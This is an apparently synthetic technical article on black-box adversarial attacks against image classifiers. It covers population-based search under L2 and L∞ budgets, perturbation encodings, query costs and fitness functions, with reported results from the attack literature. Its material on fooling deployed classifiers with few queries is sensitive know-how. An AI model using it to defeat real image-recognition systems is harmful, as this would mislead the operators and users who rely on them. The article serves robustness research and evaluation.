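# Adversarial examples by population-based search under L2 and L∞ limits

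## The attack as a constrained optimisation problem

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They found such an alteration for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

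Ordinary test accuracy gives no information about inputs that lie close to the test inputs. Researchers therefore also measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest permitted alteration. They estimate it by attacking the model and counting the inputs for which the attack finds no adversarial example. A weak attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the estimate is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

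Szegedy and colleagues found their alterations using the gradient, which gives how fast the model's error changes with each input coordinate. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so an attacker who can only submit inputs and read scores has to search by trial and error. One way to do this is population-based search, in which the attacker keeps many candidate alterations, runs the model on each, and builds the next set from the better ones.

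This line of attack took shape in 2017 and 2018. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, evolved the position and colour of a single changed pixel. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, brought in natural evolution strategies, which sample a cloud of points around the current image and move the image according to their scores. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a genetic algorithm that breeds whole perturbations. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, note that particle swarm optimisation, which also moves a group of candidates together, had produced adversarial attacks before natural evolution strategies did. The October 2026 survey by Dong,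 Wang and colleagues (2026), *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, describes all such attacks by their search space (what a candidate is) and their fitness function (the number that ranks candidates). When attacking a classifier with perturbations of limited size, the attacker also has to choose how to keep the candidates within the limit.

### What the attacker sees

The input x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and its true class is y. The classifier f turns x into K scores, one per class, often probabilities that sum to 1. The perturbation δ is the change added to x, so that f receives x + δ. A query is one evaluation of f on one input.

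An attacker with gradient access has the weights and can compute derivatives; the literature calls this the white-box or open-box setting. An attacker with score access sees only the K scores. Alzantot and colleagues specify that this attacker cannot see the architecture, the parameters, the training data or any value inside the network, including the logits, the raw numbers that the last layer turns into probabilities. Other authors count logits as scores. An attacker with label-only access, also called decision-based access, sees only the predicted class.

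Ilyas and colleagues measured how much the scores help an attacker. They attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, trying to make it assign each image to a randomly chosen class while changing no coordinate by more than 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

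The last row rests on 100 images and the other two on 1,000. The algorithms also differ, so the factor of more than 200 between the first row and the last is not due to access alone. The label-only attack needed more queries because it had no score and had to estimate one. It repeatedly added random noise to the current image and recorded how often the wanted label appeared and how high it ranked. Each estimate took queries that an attacker with score access doesn't need. The absolute numbers have since fallen, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts the strongest score-based attacks at dozens of queries and decision-based ones at thousands.

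An attacker with score access sees only the scores the operator returns, which may differ from those the model computed. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, built a wrapper that keeps the top class unchanged but shifts the returned probabilities to steer a search in a bad direction. An attack that fails against such a wrapper may have failed because of the altered scores, even if the underlying classifier is as easy to fool as before.

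### Two ways to measure a perturbation

Roith and colleagues observe that in practice one cannot rely on human perception to judge whether an input is only "slightly altered", so researchers instead use a norm to measure the length of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all coordinates.

For an input of three numbers, the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0.00) has an L∞ norm of 0.04, the size of its largest change, and an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Changing δ to (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) leaves the L∞ norm at 0.04 but raises the L2 norm to √0.0048, or about 0.069. An L∞ limit therefore lets the attacker change every coordinate by the full amount. An L2 limit restricts the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few coordinates or tiny changes to many.

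For realistic inputs, the L2 and L∞ norms of the same perturbation can differ greatly. An image for Inception-v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 coordinates, so a perturbation that changes every coordinate by 0.05 has an L∞ norm of 0.05 but an L2 norm of about 25.9. A budget of 0.05 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which norm it limits.

### The problem statement

The budget ε is the largest permitted size of the perturbation. With it, the attack becomes:

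> maximise F(δ)
>
> subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, with p = 2 or p = ∞,
>
> x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,
>
> and at most Q queries to the model.

F is the fitness, a number the attacker computes from the model's scores for x + δ. Higher values are better for the attacker. Dong et al. and Roith et al. formulate the same problem as maximising the model's loss over a permitted set. Many papers flip the sign and minimise instead, which is equivalent.

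The attacker wants a wrong prediction, not the maximum of F. Success is measured by the margin, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. The margin is negative while the prediction is correct and positive once the attack has succeeded, at which point the search can stop even if F could go higher. Before then, F has to distinguish better candidates from worse ones. A fitness of 1 for success and 0 for failure would usually give every early candidate the same 0 and leave no basis for selection, so F needs the scores to rank them.

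The size limit is an imperfect substitute for requiring that the true label stay the same, because a norm measures changes in numbers, not in what a picture shows. But it gives everyone the same rule. The range condition is easy to forget, and a perturbation can meet the size limit while violating it. In the three-number example, adding 0.04 to every coordinate satisfies an L∞ budget of 0.04 but raises the last value to 1.02, above the maximum for a pixel.

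The last condition limits the number of queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of the task, so an attack fails if it runs out of queries before the margin changes sign. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai, a company that sold access to an image classifier, charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, which put the cost of a million-query attack at about $2,400. Some papers use "query" and "budget" differently. Papers on gradient-based attacks often also count a backward pass, the computation that yields the gradient, as a query, but score access does not provide backward passes. Specialists in evolutionary computation, including Dong and colleagues, use "fixed budget" to mean a fixed number of evaluations. In what follows, the budget is always ε, and Q is the query limit.

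An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a class t chosen in advance. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat the scores 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. The margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the cat score, is −0.50. A perturbation changes the scores to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, which raises the margin to +0.05. The untargeted attack has now succeeded, but an attack targeting fox has not, because fox still has the lowest score. To make the attack targeted, the attacker changes the fitness function to reward a rise in the score of t instead of a fall in the score of the true class y. Ilyas and colleagues call the targeted task strictly harder, and success rates for the two are not directly comparable. Some untargeted success rates are also computed from targeted attacks. On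 the CIFAR-10 images, which have ten classes, Su and colleagues launched nine targeted attacks per image and counted the untargeted attack as successful if any of the nine succeeded.

### The population loop

A candidate is one member of the population and represents one perturbation. A generation is the population at one round of the search. Dong and colleagues give a general scheme that covers most of the methods. For this problem, it runs as follows.

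1. Initialise: draw N candidates, usually at random within the budget.
2. Evaluate: query the model on x + δ for each candidate and compute F. Stop if a candidate has succeeded or the queries have run out.
3. Select: choose candidates to build on, favouring those with high fitness.
4. Vary: make new candidates from them by mutation (small random changes) or recombination (mixing the values of two or more parents).
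5. Form the next generation from the new candidates and any old ones worth keeping, and return to step 2.

Step 4 can produce a candidate outside the permitted set even when both parents are inside it. For example, the parents (0.03, −0.04, 0.00) and (−0.02, 0.01, −0.04) have L2 norms of 0.05 and about 0.046. A child that takes its first two values from the first parent and its third from the second is (0.03, −0.04, −0.04), with an L2 norm of about 0.064. This child exceeds an L2 budget of 0.05 but meets an L∞ budget of 0.04. The loop therefore also needs a repair step, commonly projection, which moves an out-of-bounds candidate to the nearest permitted point.

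The loop uses only the values of F at the points it has tried, which come directly from the scores, so it never needs the derivatives of F. Su and colleagues point out that the classifier need not be differentiable, so the same search works on a model with no usable gradient.

An attacker can instead estimate the gradient by nudging each coordinate up and down and comparing the scores. Alzantot and colleagues calculated that zeroth-order optimisation, an attack of this type, needs two queries per coordinate, or 536,406 queries for a single step on Inception-v3. Updating one random coordinate at a time reduces a step to two queries, but progress can be slow with so many coordinates. Population methods avoid querying each coordinate separately because every query tests a change to many coordinates together. Some of them still estimate a gradient. Natural evolution strategies, for example, use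 their population to do so from random directions instead of single coordinates. "Gradient-free" therefore means that the attacker can't obtain gradients from the model, though the attacker may still estimate them from its outputs.

### What a population buys, and what it costs

The natural alternative to population-based search is a search with one candidate. Javeri and colleagues describe the usual form, random search, which proposes a random step, queries the model, and keeps the step only if the true class's score falls. Each trial uses one query, which raises the question of why an attack should maintain a whole population.

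Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, gives the standard reasons for searching with a population. Different members can explore different regions, which lowers the risk that the search ends on a poor local optimum, a point that no small change improves. Recombination can also combine useful parts of two solutions, which is impossible with a single candidate. For an attacker, the scores of many nearby points have a further use, because they show which way F tends to rise. Evolution strategies rely on this information.

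All of this depends on the members staying different. Sudholt's main concern is premature convergence, where the population collapses into near-copies of one solution and amounts to a local search with extra overhead. He reviews an example on strings of n bits, where a string's value is its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger. This gives two peaks, all ones and all zeros. In the plain algorithm, a mutated child replaces the worst member whenever it is at least as good. For populations that are small relative to n/log n, this algorithm almost never finds both peaks, even in nⁿ⁻¹ steps, because copies of the first peak found take over the population. If each child instead competes only with its own parent, the members climb independently, and a population of μ ends up with both peaks with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ), which is 99.8% for ten members. The expected time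 is of order μn log n.

An attacker needs only one adversarial example, so the search does not have to find both peaks. The result matters when the first peak the population reaches still has a negative margin. It is a theorem about a toy function and cannot be used to predict query counts on images. But the one-pixel attack uses the same parent-against-child rule, and Su and colleagues cite the rule's effect on diversity as a reason for choosing their method.

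Every new member of every generation needs a query. Su and colleagues used 400 candidates and up to 100 rounds of 400 children, so an attack that never triggers their early stopping uses 40,400 queries. Under a limit of 10,000 queries, a population of 400 gets 25 rounds of evaluation, the first of which is spent on random starting points, while a search that keeps a single candidate can try nearly 10,000 steps. The attacker can send a generation as one batch, since its members do not depend on each other's scores, but this saves time, not queries. Whether a population makes better use of the queries than a single candidate depends on the model and the limit, and there is no general reason to expect that it will.

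### Fixed budget and minimum distortion

Szegedy and colleagues set no budget and instead looked for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that makes the model output a chosen label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Since solving this exactly is hard, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's loss for the chosen label, adjusting the weight by line search and using a gradient-based solver for each setting. This method would be exact if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex in general, so the result is an approximation.

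In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) treat the two problems as parts of a single problem, in which the attacker wants both a confident error and a small perturbation but must trade one against the other. The fixed-budget problem stated above fixes the perturbation's size and seeks the most confident error, while the minimum-distortion problem requires an error and minimises the size. Alzantot and colleagues say that the attacker in GenAttack also wants to minimise the distance, but their algorithm solves the fixed-budget problem, because their formula sets an upper limit on the distance and the algorithm takes that limit as an input.

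Minimum distances give more information than a fixed-budget attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use them to estimate robust accuracy at every budget at once. For any ε, the estimate is the share of inputs whose smallest known adversarial perturbation is larger than ε. Suppose a model classifies five inputs correctly and the distances found are 0.01, 0.03, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10. Estimated robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0.02, 40% at 0.05 and 20% at 0.08. A fixed-budget attack at 0.05 could at best give only the 40% figure.

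The missing points can matter because two models' curves may cross, so that the more robust model at one budget is the less robust at another. Scionis and colleagues tested values of ε other than those that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses for its rankings. On CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet under L∞, all ten models moved by at least two.

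Population searches mostly use the fixed-budget form because the first generation is easy to construct. Any random point within the budget and the valid range is a legal candidate. In the minimum-distortion problem, a candidate is legal only if the model already misclassifies it, and most of the effort goes into finding such a point near x. An attacker who wants the minimum can run the fixed-budget search repeatedly, halving the interval of possible budgets each time. Eight runs narrow the interval to 1/256 of its starting width and use up to eight times as many queries as a single run. The resulting distance may be too large, because a run can fail at some ε even when an adversarial example exists within that budget.

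## How an image perturbation is encoded

In the simplest encoding, a candidate holds one number for each colour channel of each pixel, and the attacker adds these numbers to the image. A 32 × 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, needs 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 variables. A 224 × 224 image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, needs 150,528. This encoding can express every permitted perturbation, but the search slows down as the number of variables grows. On large images, attackers therefore often search a smaller set of variables and convert them into pixel changes.

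### Why the number of variables matters

If the attacker takes a small step from the current image in a random direction, the fitness F changes by roughly the product of the step's length, the gradient's length, and the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. F rises most steeply when the cosine is 1.

The cosine between a random direction and the gradient is usually close to zero. If the direction is a vector u of length 1 and the axes are rotated so that the gradient points along the first one, the cosine is u₁. The squares u₁², …, u_d² add up to 1, and u is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is about 0.018 for 3,072 variables and 0.0026 for 150,528. On the larger image, a random step typically changes F by about 0.26% of what the best step of the same length would gain, and it is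 as likely to lower F as to raise it.

The best combination of N random directions typically has a cosine of about √(N/d) when N is smaller than d, so the cosine grows slowly with population size. On the larger image, the attacker needs 49 directions to match a single direction on the smaller one, and 37,632 to reach a cosine of 0.5.

Using fewer variables helps only if the directions kept hold more than their proportional share of the gradient's squared length. Suppose an encoding covers k independent directions that hold a share ρ of that squared length. A random direction within the encoding then has a typical cosine of √(ρ/k) with the full gradient. If the attacker picks the k directions at random, ρ is about k/d and the cosine is about 1/√d, the same as for the direct encoding. By contrast, with k = 2,352 and ρ = 25%, the cosine is about 0.010, which is four times as large.

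### The general form

Roith and colleagues write all the encodings they test in one form. A candidate is a point s in some search space, and a map T applies it to the original image:

> x_adv = T(s; x), subject to ‖T(s; x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The perturbation is δ = T(s; x) − x. For the direct encoding, T(s; x) = R(x + s), where R clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. If s meets the L2 or L∞ limit, so does δ, because the original pixel is in range and clipping only moves the new value back towards it. For example, a pixel at 0.98 with 0.04 added is clipped to 1.00, so it changes by 0.02.

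The direct encoding works on small images. Roith and colleagues tested natural evolution strategies on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. They reached the target class on every image, using about 1,820 queries on average. For ImageNet they used smaller search spaces. The table gives example sizes for a 224 × 224 colour image.

| Encoding | Variables | What it cannot produce |
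|---|---|---|
| One number per pixel and channel | 150,528 | Nothing excluded |
| Tiles on a 32 × 32 grid | 3,072 | Variation within a tile |
| 28 × 28 lowest cosine frequencies per channel | 2,352 | Fine detail and sharp edges |
| One pixel, by position and colour | 5 | Changes to two or more pixels |
| +ε or −ε at every coordinate | 150,528, with two values each | Changes smaller than ε |

### Low-resolution noise

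Here a candidate is a small image of h × w × 3 numbers, which the attacker enlarges to full size and adds to x. Tiling (nearest-neighbour interpolation) copies each number across a square block of pixels. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring numbers, so the result has no visible blocks.

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, credit tiling to Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, who noticed that the gradient takes similar values at nearby pixels. If the gradient barely varies within a tile, using one number for the whole tile loses little information, and the small grid captures far more of the gradient than its size would suggest. The encoding fails where an attack depends on changing adjacent pixels in opposite directions.

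An L∞ limit on the perturbation can be applied unchanged to s. Tiling only copies values, so the largest pixel change equals the largest absolute value in s, and bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages, which can't exceed it. An L2 limit has to be rescaled for tiling, because each number in s fills a tile of b × b pixels, which makes the perturbation's L2 norm b times that of s. On a 224 × 224 image with tiles of 7 × 7 pixels, an L2 limit of 3.0 on the perturbation becomes a limit of about 0.43 on s.

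Meunier and colleagues found that tiled noise can fool a network without any search. They divided the image into equal tiles, added +ε or −ε to each tile at random, and queried the model once. At ε = 0.05, this single attempt often succeeded on ImageNet classifiers. The same number of tiles worked best for all three networks they tested and at every noise level. Inception-v3 resisted the attack better than VGG16 and ResNet-50. They suggest that its parallel filters of different sizes weaken the effect of any one tile size. They tested this explanation using single random attacks with various numbers of tiles, but the networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filter size.

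A finer grid can raise the success rate, but also the average number of queries. Meunier and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 10,000 images with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. They used covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), an evolution strategy that learns which variables to change together. With 30 tiles, it succeeded on 98.9% of images and used 589 queries on average. With 50 tiles, it succeeded on 99.2% and used 630. (The main text does not specify whether 30 and 50 are tiles per side or in total.) Two other optimisers showed the same pattern. Some of the extra queries may come from harder images on which only the finer grid succeeds.

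A small grid also reduces the computation CMA needs, because CMA maintains a d × d matrix for d variables. This matrix has about 22.7 billion entries for 150,528 variables, but about 9.4 million for 3,072.

### Low-frequency cosine waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites each colour channel as a sum of cosine waves, ranging from a uniform shade through broad gradations to fine ripples. Each wave has a coefficient that gives its strength. The attacker searches over the coefficients of the lowest frequencies and sets the others to zero. Roith and colleagues keep 28 frequencies in each direction, which gives 3 × 28² = 2,352 variables, 1/64 as many as in the direct encoding. The resulting perturbations are smooth and cannot contain an isolated dot or a sharp edge.

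This encoding suits the L2 norm. With the right scaling, the waves form an orthonormal basis, meaning that each wave bₖ has length 1 and any two different waves have an inner product of zero. For the perturbation δ = Σ sₖbₖ this gives:

> ‖δ‖₂² = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ (bⱼ · bₖ) = Σₖ sₖ² = ‖s‖₂².

The terms with j ≠ k are zero. The attacker can therefore apply the L2 limit to the coefficients before converting them into pixels, and the clipping that follows can only shrink the perturbation.

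The same shortcut fails for L∞. In an image of two grey pixels, the two basis vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Setting both coefficients to 0.05 gives the perturbation (0.071, 0). The coefficients and the perturbation have the same L2 norm, 0.071, but the L∞ norm is 0.05 for the coefficients and 0.071 for the perturbation.

The mismatch is larger on a full-size 224 × 224 channel. A single coefficient of ε on the uniform shade changes each pixel by only ε/224, but if all 784 low-frequency coefficients equal ε, the waves add up at one corner of the image and change the corner pixel by about 6.8ε. An attacker working under an L∞ limit therefore has to convert each candidate to pixels before enforcing the limit.

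Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested the value of low frequencies with SimBA, a random search that keeps one candidate. It picks an unused basis vector and adds 0.2 times that vector to the image. If the true class's probability does not fall, it tries subtracting the vector, and if that fails too, it moves on. The basis can be single pixel values or, in SimBA-DCT, cosine waves. Because the vectors are orthonormal and never reused, T steps give an L2 norm of at most 0.2√T. The norm reaches 3.0 after 225 accepted steps. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still calls SimBA a strong baseline.

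On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that 98% of low-frequency waves lowered the true class's probability when added to or subtracted from the image. For single pixel values, the share was 73% and the average drop was smaller. This supports the idea that low frequencies contain a disproportionate share of the gradient. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the median attack took 582 queries with cosine waves and 944 with pixels.

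The pixel result also makes the 1/√d argument less important. The attack needed 944 queries in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so an attacker doesn't have to estimate the gradient well. Guo and colleagues reason that if the decision boundary is close, the exact direction matters little, and many small gains are enough to cross it.

In their targeted attacks, excluding high frequencies made the search faster but less reliable. The cosine version, SimBA-DCT, needed a median of 4,854 queries, against 7,038 for the pixel version. But after 60,000 queries it still had no adversarial example for about 2.5% of images, even though it starts with an eighth of the frequencies and adds more whenever it runs out. The pixel version succeeded on all the images.

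Roith and colleagues ran population searches in the cosine space with an L2 budget of 3.0. This budget, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, allows a change of about 0.008 per coordinate, or two of the 255 brightness steps. One of their methods, consensus-based optimisation, pulls the candidates towards a weighted average that favours the fitter ones, and adds noise to keep the candidates apart. The table shows their untargeted results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 and on ImageNet with Inception-v3.

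| Method | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNet success | Average L2 norm, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies | 100% | 68.7% | 3.0 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 99.8% | 19.6% | 2.9 |
| Consensus-based, noise in one coefficient at a time | not tested | 59.1% | 3.1 |
| SimBA-DCT, published figures | 100% | 97.8% | 3.1 |
| SimBA-DCT, re-run by Roith and colleagues | not tested | 86.9% | 4.6 |

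On CIFAR-10, the population method consensus-based optimisation averaged 193 queries over all images, including the few failures, while SimBA-DCT averaged 353. On ImageNet, the simple coordinate search succeeded far more often than any population method.

That advantage is hard to measure exactly, because SimBA-DCT did not have to stay within the L2 budget of 3.0, and some of its successes exceeded it. The average norm of its perturbations was slightly above the budget in the published figures and about 50% above it in the re-run. Roith and colleagues could not reproduce the published figures and suspect a difference in set-up, possibly in the choice of images.

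The results for consensus-based optimisation are easier to interpret because only the noise changes, not the encoding or the budget. Changing one coefficient at a time, as SimBA-DCT does, raised the success rate from 19.6% to 59.1%. A good encoding can therefore still give poor results if the search varies its variables unsuitably. Roith and colleagues also point out that SimBA-DCT starts in a very small space, since it has moved in at most k directions after k steps. A population method with Gaussian noise changes all 2,352 coefficients from the start.

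### A few pixels

Su and colleagues encode a changed pixel with five numbers, two for its position and three for its red, green and blue values. Changing P pixels takes 5P variables, whatever the size of the image. Because the search also chooses the positions, the candidates do not lie in one fixed set of directions. On a 32 × 32 image, a one-pixel candidate lies in one of 1,024 three-dimensional slices of the input space, one for each pixel.

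The encoding limits how many pixels a candidate can change, which some papers call an L0 limit, but not how strongly it can change them, so it enforces neither an L2 nor an L∞ budget. In the successful attacks of Su and colleagues, the average change per colour channel was between 123 and 158 on the 255-step scale, depending on the network. That is 0.48 to 0.62 on the scale from 0 to 1, about ten times an L∞ budget of 0.05. The L2 norm stays small because all other coordinates of the perturbation are zero. Even turning a black pixel white gives an L2 norm of only √3, or about 1.73.

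*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. Whether a network can resist ordinary attacks but not one-pixel attacks depends on the norm. An L2 budget of 3.0 permits every possible one-pixel change, so a network with no adversarial example within that budget has no one-pixel adversarial example either. A network with no adversarial example within an L∞ budget of 0.05 may still have a one-pixel adversarial example.

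On a version of the CIFAR-10 test set from the competition site Kaggle, Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack succeeded on 63.5% to 72.9% of images across three networks. On the original test set, it succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2%. The Kaggle images contain added noise and other distortions, and the sample included images that the networks already misclassified. The lower figures use only correctly classified images and are the better measure of the attack. On ImageNet, the attack changed the prediction of the network AlexNet for about 24 of 150 images (16.04%).

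Allowing more pixels to change raised the success rate. On the Kaggle images, going from one pixel to three raised targeted success against one network from 19.8% to 40.6%, and going from one pixel to five raised targeted success against another network from 23.2% to 44.0%. Small changes can also be enough when the attacker can change several pixels. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a five-pixel attack whose fitness function also penalises large changes, and its average change was 19.39 brightness steps per channel.

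The search is difficult even with only five variables. Roith and colleagues let the position vary continuously and round it to a pixel, so F stays constant as the position moves within a pixel and can jump when it crosses into the next one. They found only weak structure in F as a function of position, so selection does little to guide the search towards better positions. They also note that if each colour channel can take only two values, there are 2³ × 224² = 401,408 possible one-pixel changes, and an attacker with that many queries can try them all instead of searching.

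### Two values per coordinate

The opposite approach sets each coordinate of δ to +ε or −ε, the full L∞ budget, and searches only over the signs. Each candidate is therefore a corner of the cube of permitted perturbations.

This encoding uses only corners because F is often close to linear over a small budget, so F(δ) ≈ F(0) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the i-th component of the gradient. Each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best permitted point is a corner. Meunier and colleagues cite an observation by Moon, An and Song that a strong gradient-based attack ends up mostly at corners. Where F curves, the best point may lie inside the cube, and this encoding can't reach it.

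Apart from clipping, the L∞ norm equals ε by construction, so the attacker doesn't need to enforce the L∞ limit. The L2 norm is also fixed at ε√d, which is about 19.4 for a 224 × 224 colour image with ε = 0.05. To meet an L2 budget of 3.0, the attacker would have to cut the change to 0.008 at every coordinate, and so could not concentrate the perturbation where it has the most effect.

Evolution strategies work with continuous variables, so Meunier and colleagues gave each tile two of them, a and b. The tile receives +ε with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ) and −ε otherwise. When a = b, the two signs are equally likely, and when a exceeds b by 5, the sign is positive 99.3% of the time. They compared this with a continuous encoding, in which each tile receives ε·tanh(τ) for a free variable τ. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, this perturbation also stays within the limit of ε, and it can take any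 value inside it. The table shows results for both encodings on Inception-v3, using a form of CMA that adapts a separate step size for each variable.

| Task | Continuous: success, median queries | Two-valued: success, median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 30 tiles | 97.2%, 189 | 97.7%, 20 |
| Untargeted, 50 tiles | 98.7%, 191 | 97.4%, 38 |
| Targeted, 50 tiles | 94.0%, 3,797 | 64.2%, 4,619 |

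In the untargeted attacks, the two-valued version needed a small fraction of the continuous version's queries on a typical image. It starts with random signs at full strength, and this tiled noise often succeeds in a single attempt. Meunier and colleagues say that its success rate is lower because it searches only corners. In their results, its success rate was lower at 50 tiles but slightly higher at 30. With a fitness function based on the margin, the continuous version was slightly ahead at both tile counts.

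The low targeted success rate, 64.2% against 94.0%, is probably due in large part to how the search handled the signs. Two queries with the same a and b can receive different signs and so different scores, and this noise makes candidates harder to rank. The result is not strong evidence that corners are too restrictive, because the method of Moon and colleagues also searches only corners, and it reached the target on every image in the same experiment. Adversarial corners therefore existed for every image, although perhaps not all fit the 50-tile grid.

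### The latent space of a generative model

A generative model turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The space of these lists is its latent space. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched the latent space of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their lists had 100 numbers for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10. The generator g takes a list s and a class label k and produces an image, and the attacker looks for an s whose image the classifier gives a label other than k.

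This encoding can represent changes that the others can hardly reach under a small budget, such as a different slant to a digit or a different view of an aeroplane. It can't represent images that the generator can't produce, including most images with adversarial noise.

It also changes the problem, because the adversarial image is g(s, k) and the original x does not appear in the formula. With no perturbation to measure, neither an L2 nor an L∞ budget applies. In the norm-limited problem, the budget justifies assuming that the true label has stayed the same. Here the attacker has to trust that the generator produced a recognizable image of class k. If it produces a 3 that looks like a 9, and the classifier answers 9, the fault lies with the generator. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the generated images, but they report no ratings by people. In their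 closer look at the digit 3, the classifier answered 9 in more than 70% of the confident errors.

Their success rates, up to 35% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10, also differ from ordinary ones because they are shares of all the images generated during the search. An ordinary success rate counts each attacked input once, however many adversarial examples the search finds for it. On MNIST, the better of two fitness functions produced 523,273 misclassified images out of 1.5 million. Many of these may be near-copies from the same run, since each generation descends from the last.

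An attacker could restore the original problem by choosing a real image x and accepting only lists for which ‖g(s, k) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. Limiting s would not be enough, because the generator is nonlinear and a small change in s can change many pixels by a large amount. The generator may also be unable to produce any image within ε of x, which would leave the search with no permitted candidates.

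## Fitness functions that rank candidates by class scores

The attacker can compute the fitness F from the K class scores in several ways. Switching formulas requires no extra queries, but it changes which candidates the search keeps and builds on.

### The common formulas

Let f_k be the model's score for class k on the input x + δ, y the true class and t the target of a targeted attack. The scores here are probabilities that sum to 1. Common choices of fitness are:

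> Fall in confidence: F = f_y(x) − f_y(x + δ)
>
> Cross-entropy: F = −log f_y
>
> Margin: F = max over k ≠ y of f_k, minus f_y
>
> Targeted log-odds: F = log f_t − log Σ f_k, summing over k ≠ t

The original score f_y(x) is the same for every candidate, so the first formula ranks candidates by f_y alone. Cross-entropy, the loss developers usually minimise when they train a classifier, rises whenever f_y falls, so it gives the same ranking.

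In GenAttack, Alzantot and colleagues use the log-odds F = log f_t − log Σ_{j≠t} f_j as the fitness, where f_t is the target class's score. This ranks candidates in the same order as f_t alone and changes only how far apart their fitness values are. They explain that the second term also rewards a fall in the other classes' scores, but those scores sum to 1 − f_t, so F equals log(f_t / (1 − f_t)), which rises exactly when f_t rises.

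The margin is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than y, which means the model errs and an untargeted attack has succeeded. A margin of zero is a tie. Roith and colleagues define the margin in the same way but mistakenly print the success condition as a value below zero, which would make every correctly classified image an adversarial example already. *Dashed Line Defense* subtracts the best wrong score from the true score instead, so a value below zero is the correct condition there.

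With K classes, the true-class confidence f_y determines whether a candidate is misclassified only if it is above 1/2 or below 1/K. If f_y is above 1/2, no other class can score higher. If f_y is below 1/K, the other classes average more than 1/K, so at least one of them scores higher than the true class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a candidate with f_y between 0.10 and 0.50 may or may not be misclassified.

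The log-odds are positive only when the target's score f_t exceeds 1/2, but the model can predict the target class at a lower score. If the target has 0.40 and the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25, the attack has succeeded, although the log-odds are −0.41. GenAttack therefore checks the predicted class separately. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019), a genetic-algorithm attack, bases its targeted fitness on the target's score minus the true class's score, which can be positive even when the attack has failed. If the target has 0.30, the true class 0.20 and a third class 0.50, the difference is positive, but the model predicts the third class.

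### When the formulas disagree

Suppose the original image has a true-class score of 0.90 and the search has produced two candidates. Candidate A lowers the true-class score to 0.40, and four other classes score 0.15 each. Candidate B lowers the true-class score only to 0.45, but one other class scores 0.44.

| Fitness | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
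| Cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.80 | A |
| Margin | −0.25 | −0.01 | B |
| Log of best wrong score over true score | −0.98 | −0.02 | B |

B is closer to misclassification. Its prediction changes once slightly more than 0.005 of the score moves from the true class to the highest-scoring other class, compared with slightly more than 0.125 for A. A search that ranks candidates by confidence would still place A above B.

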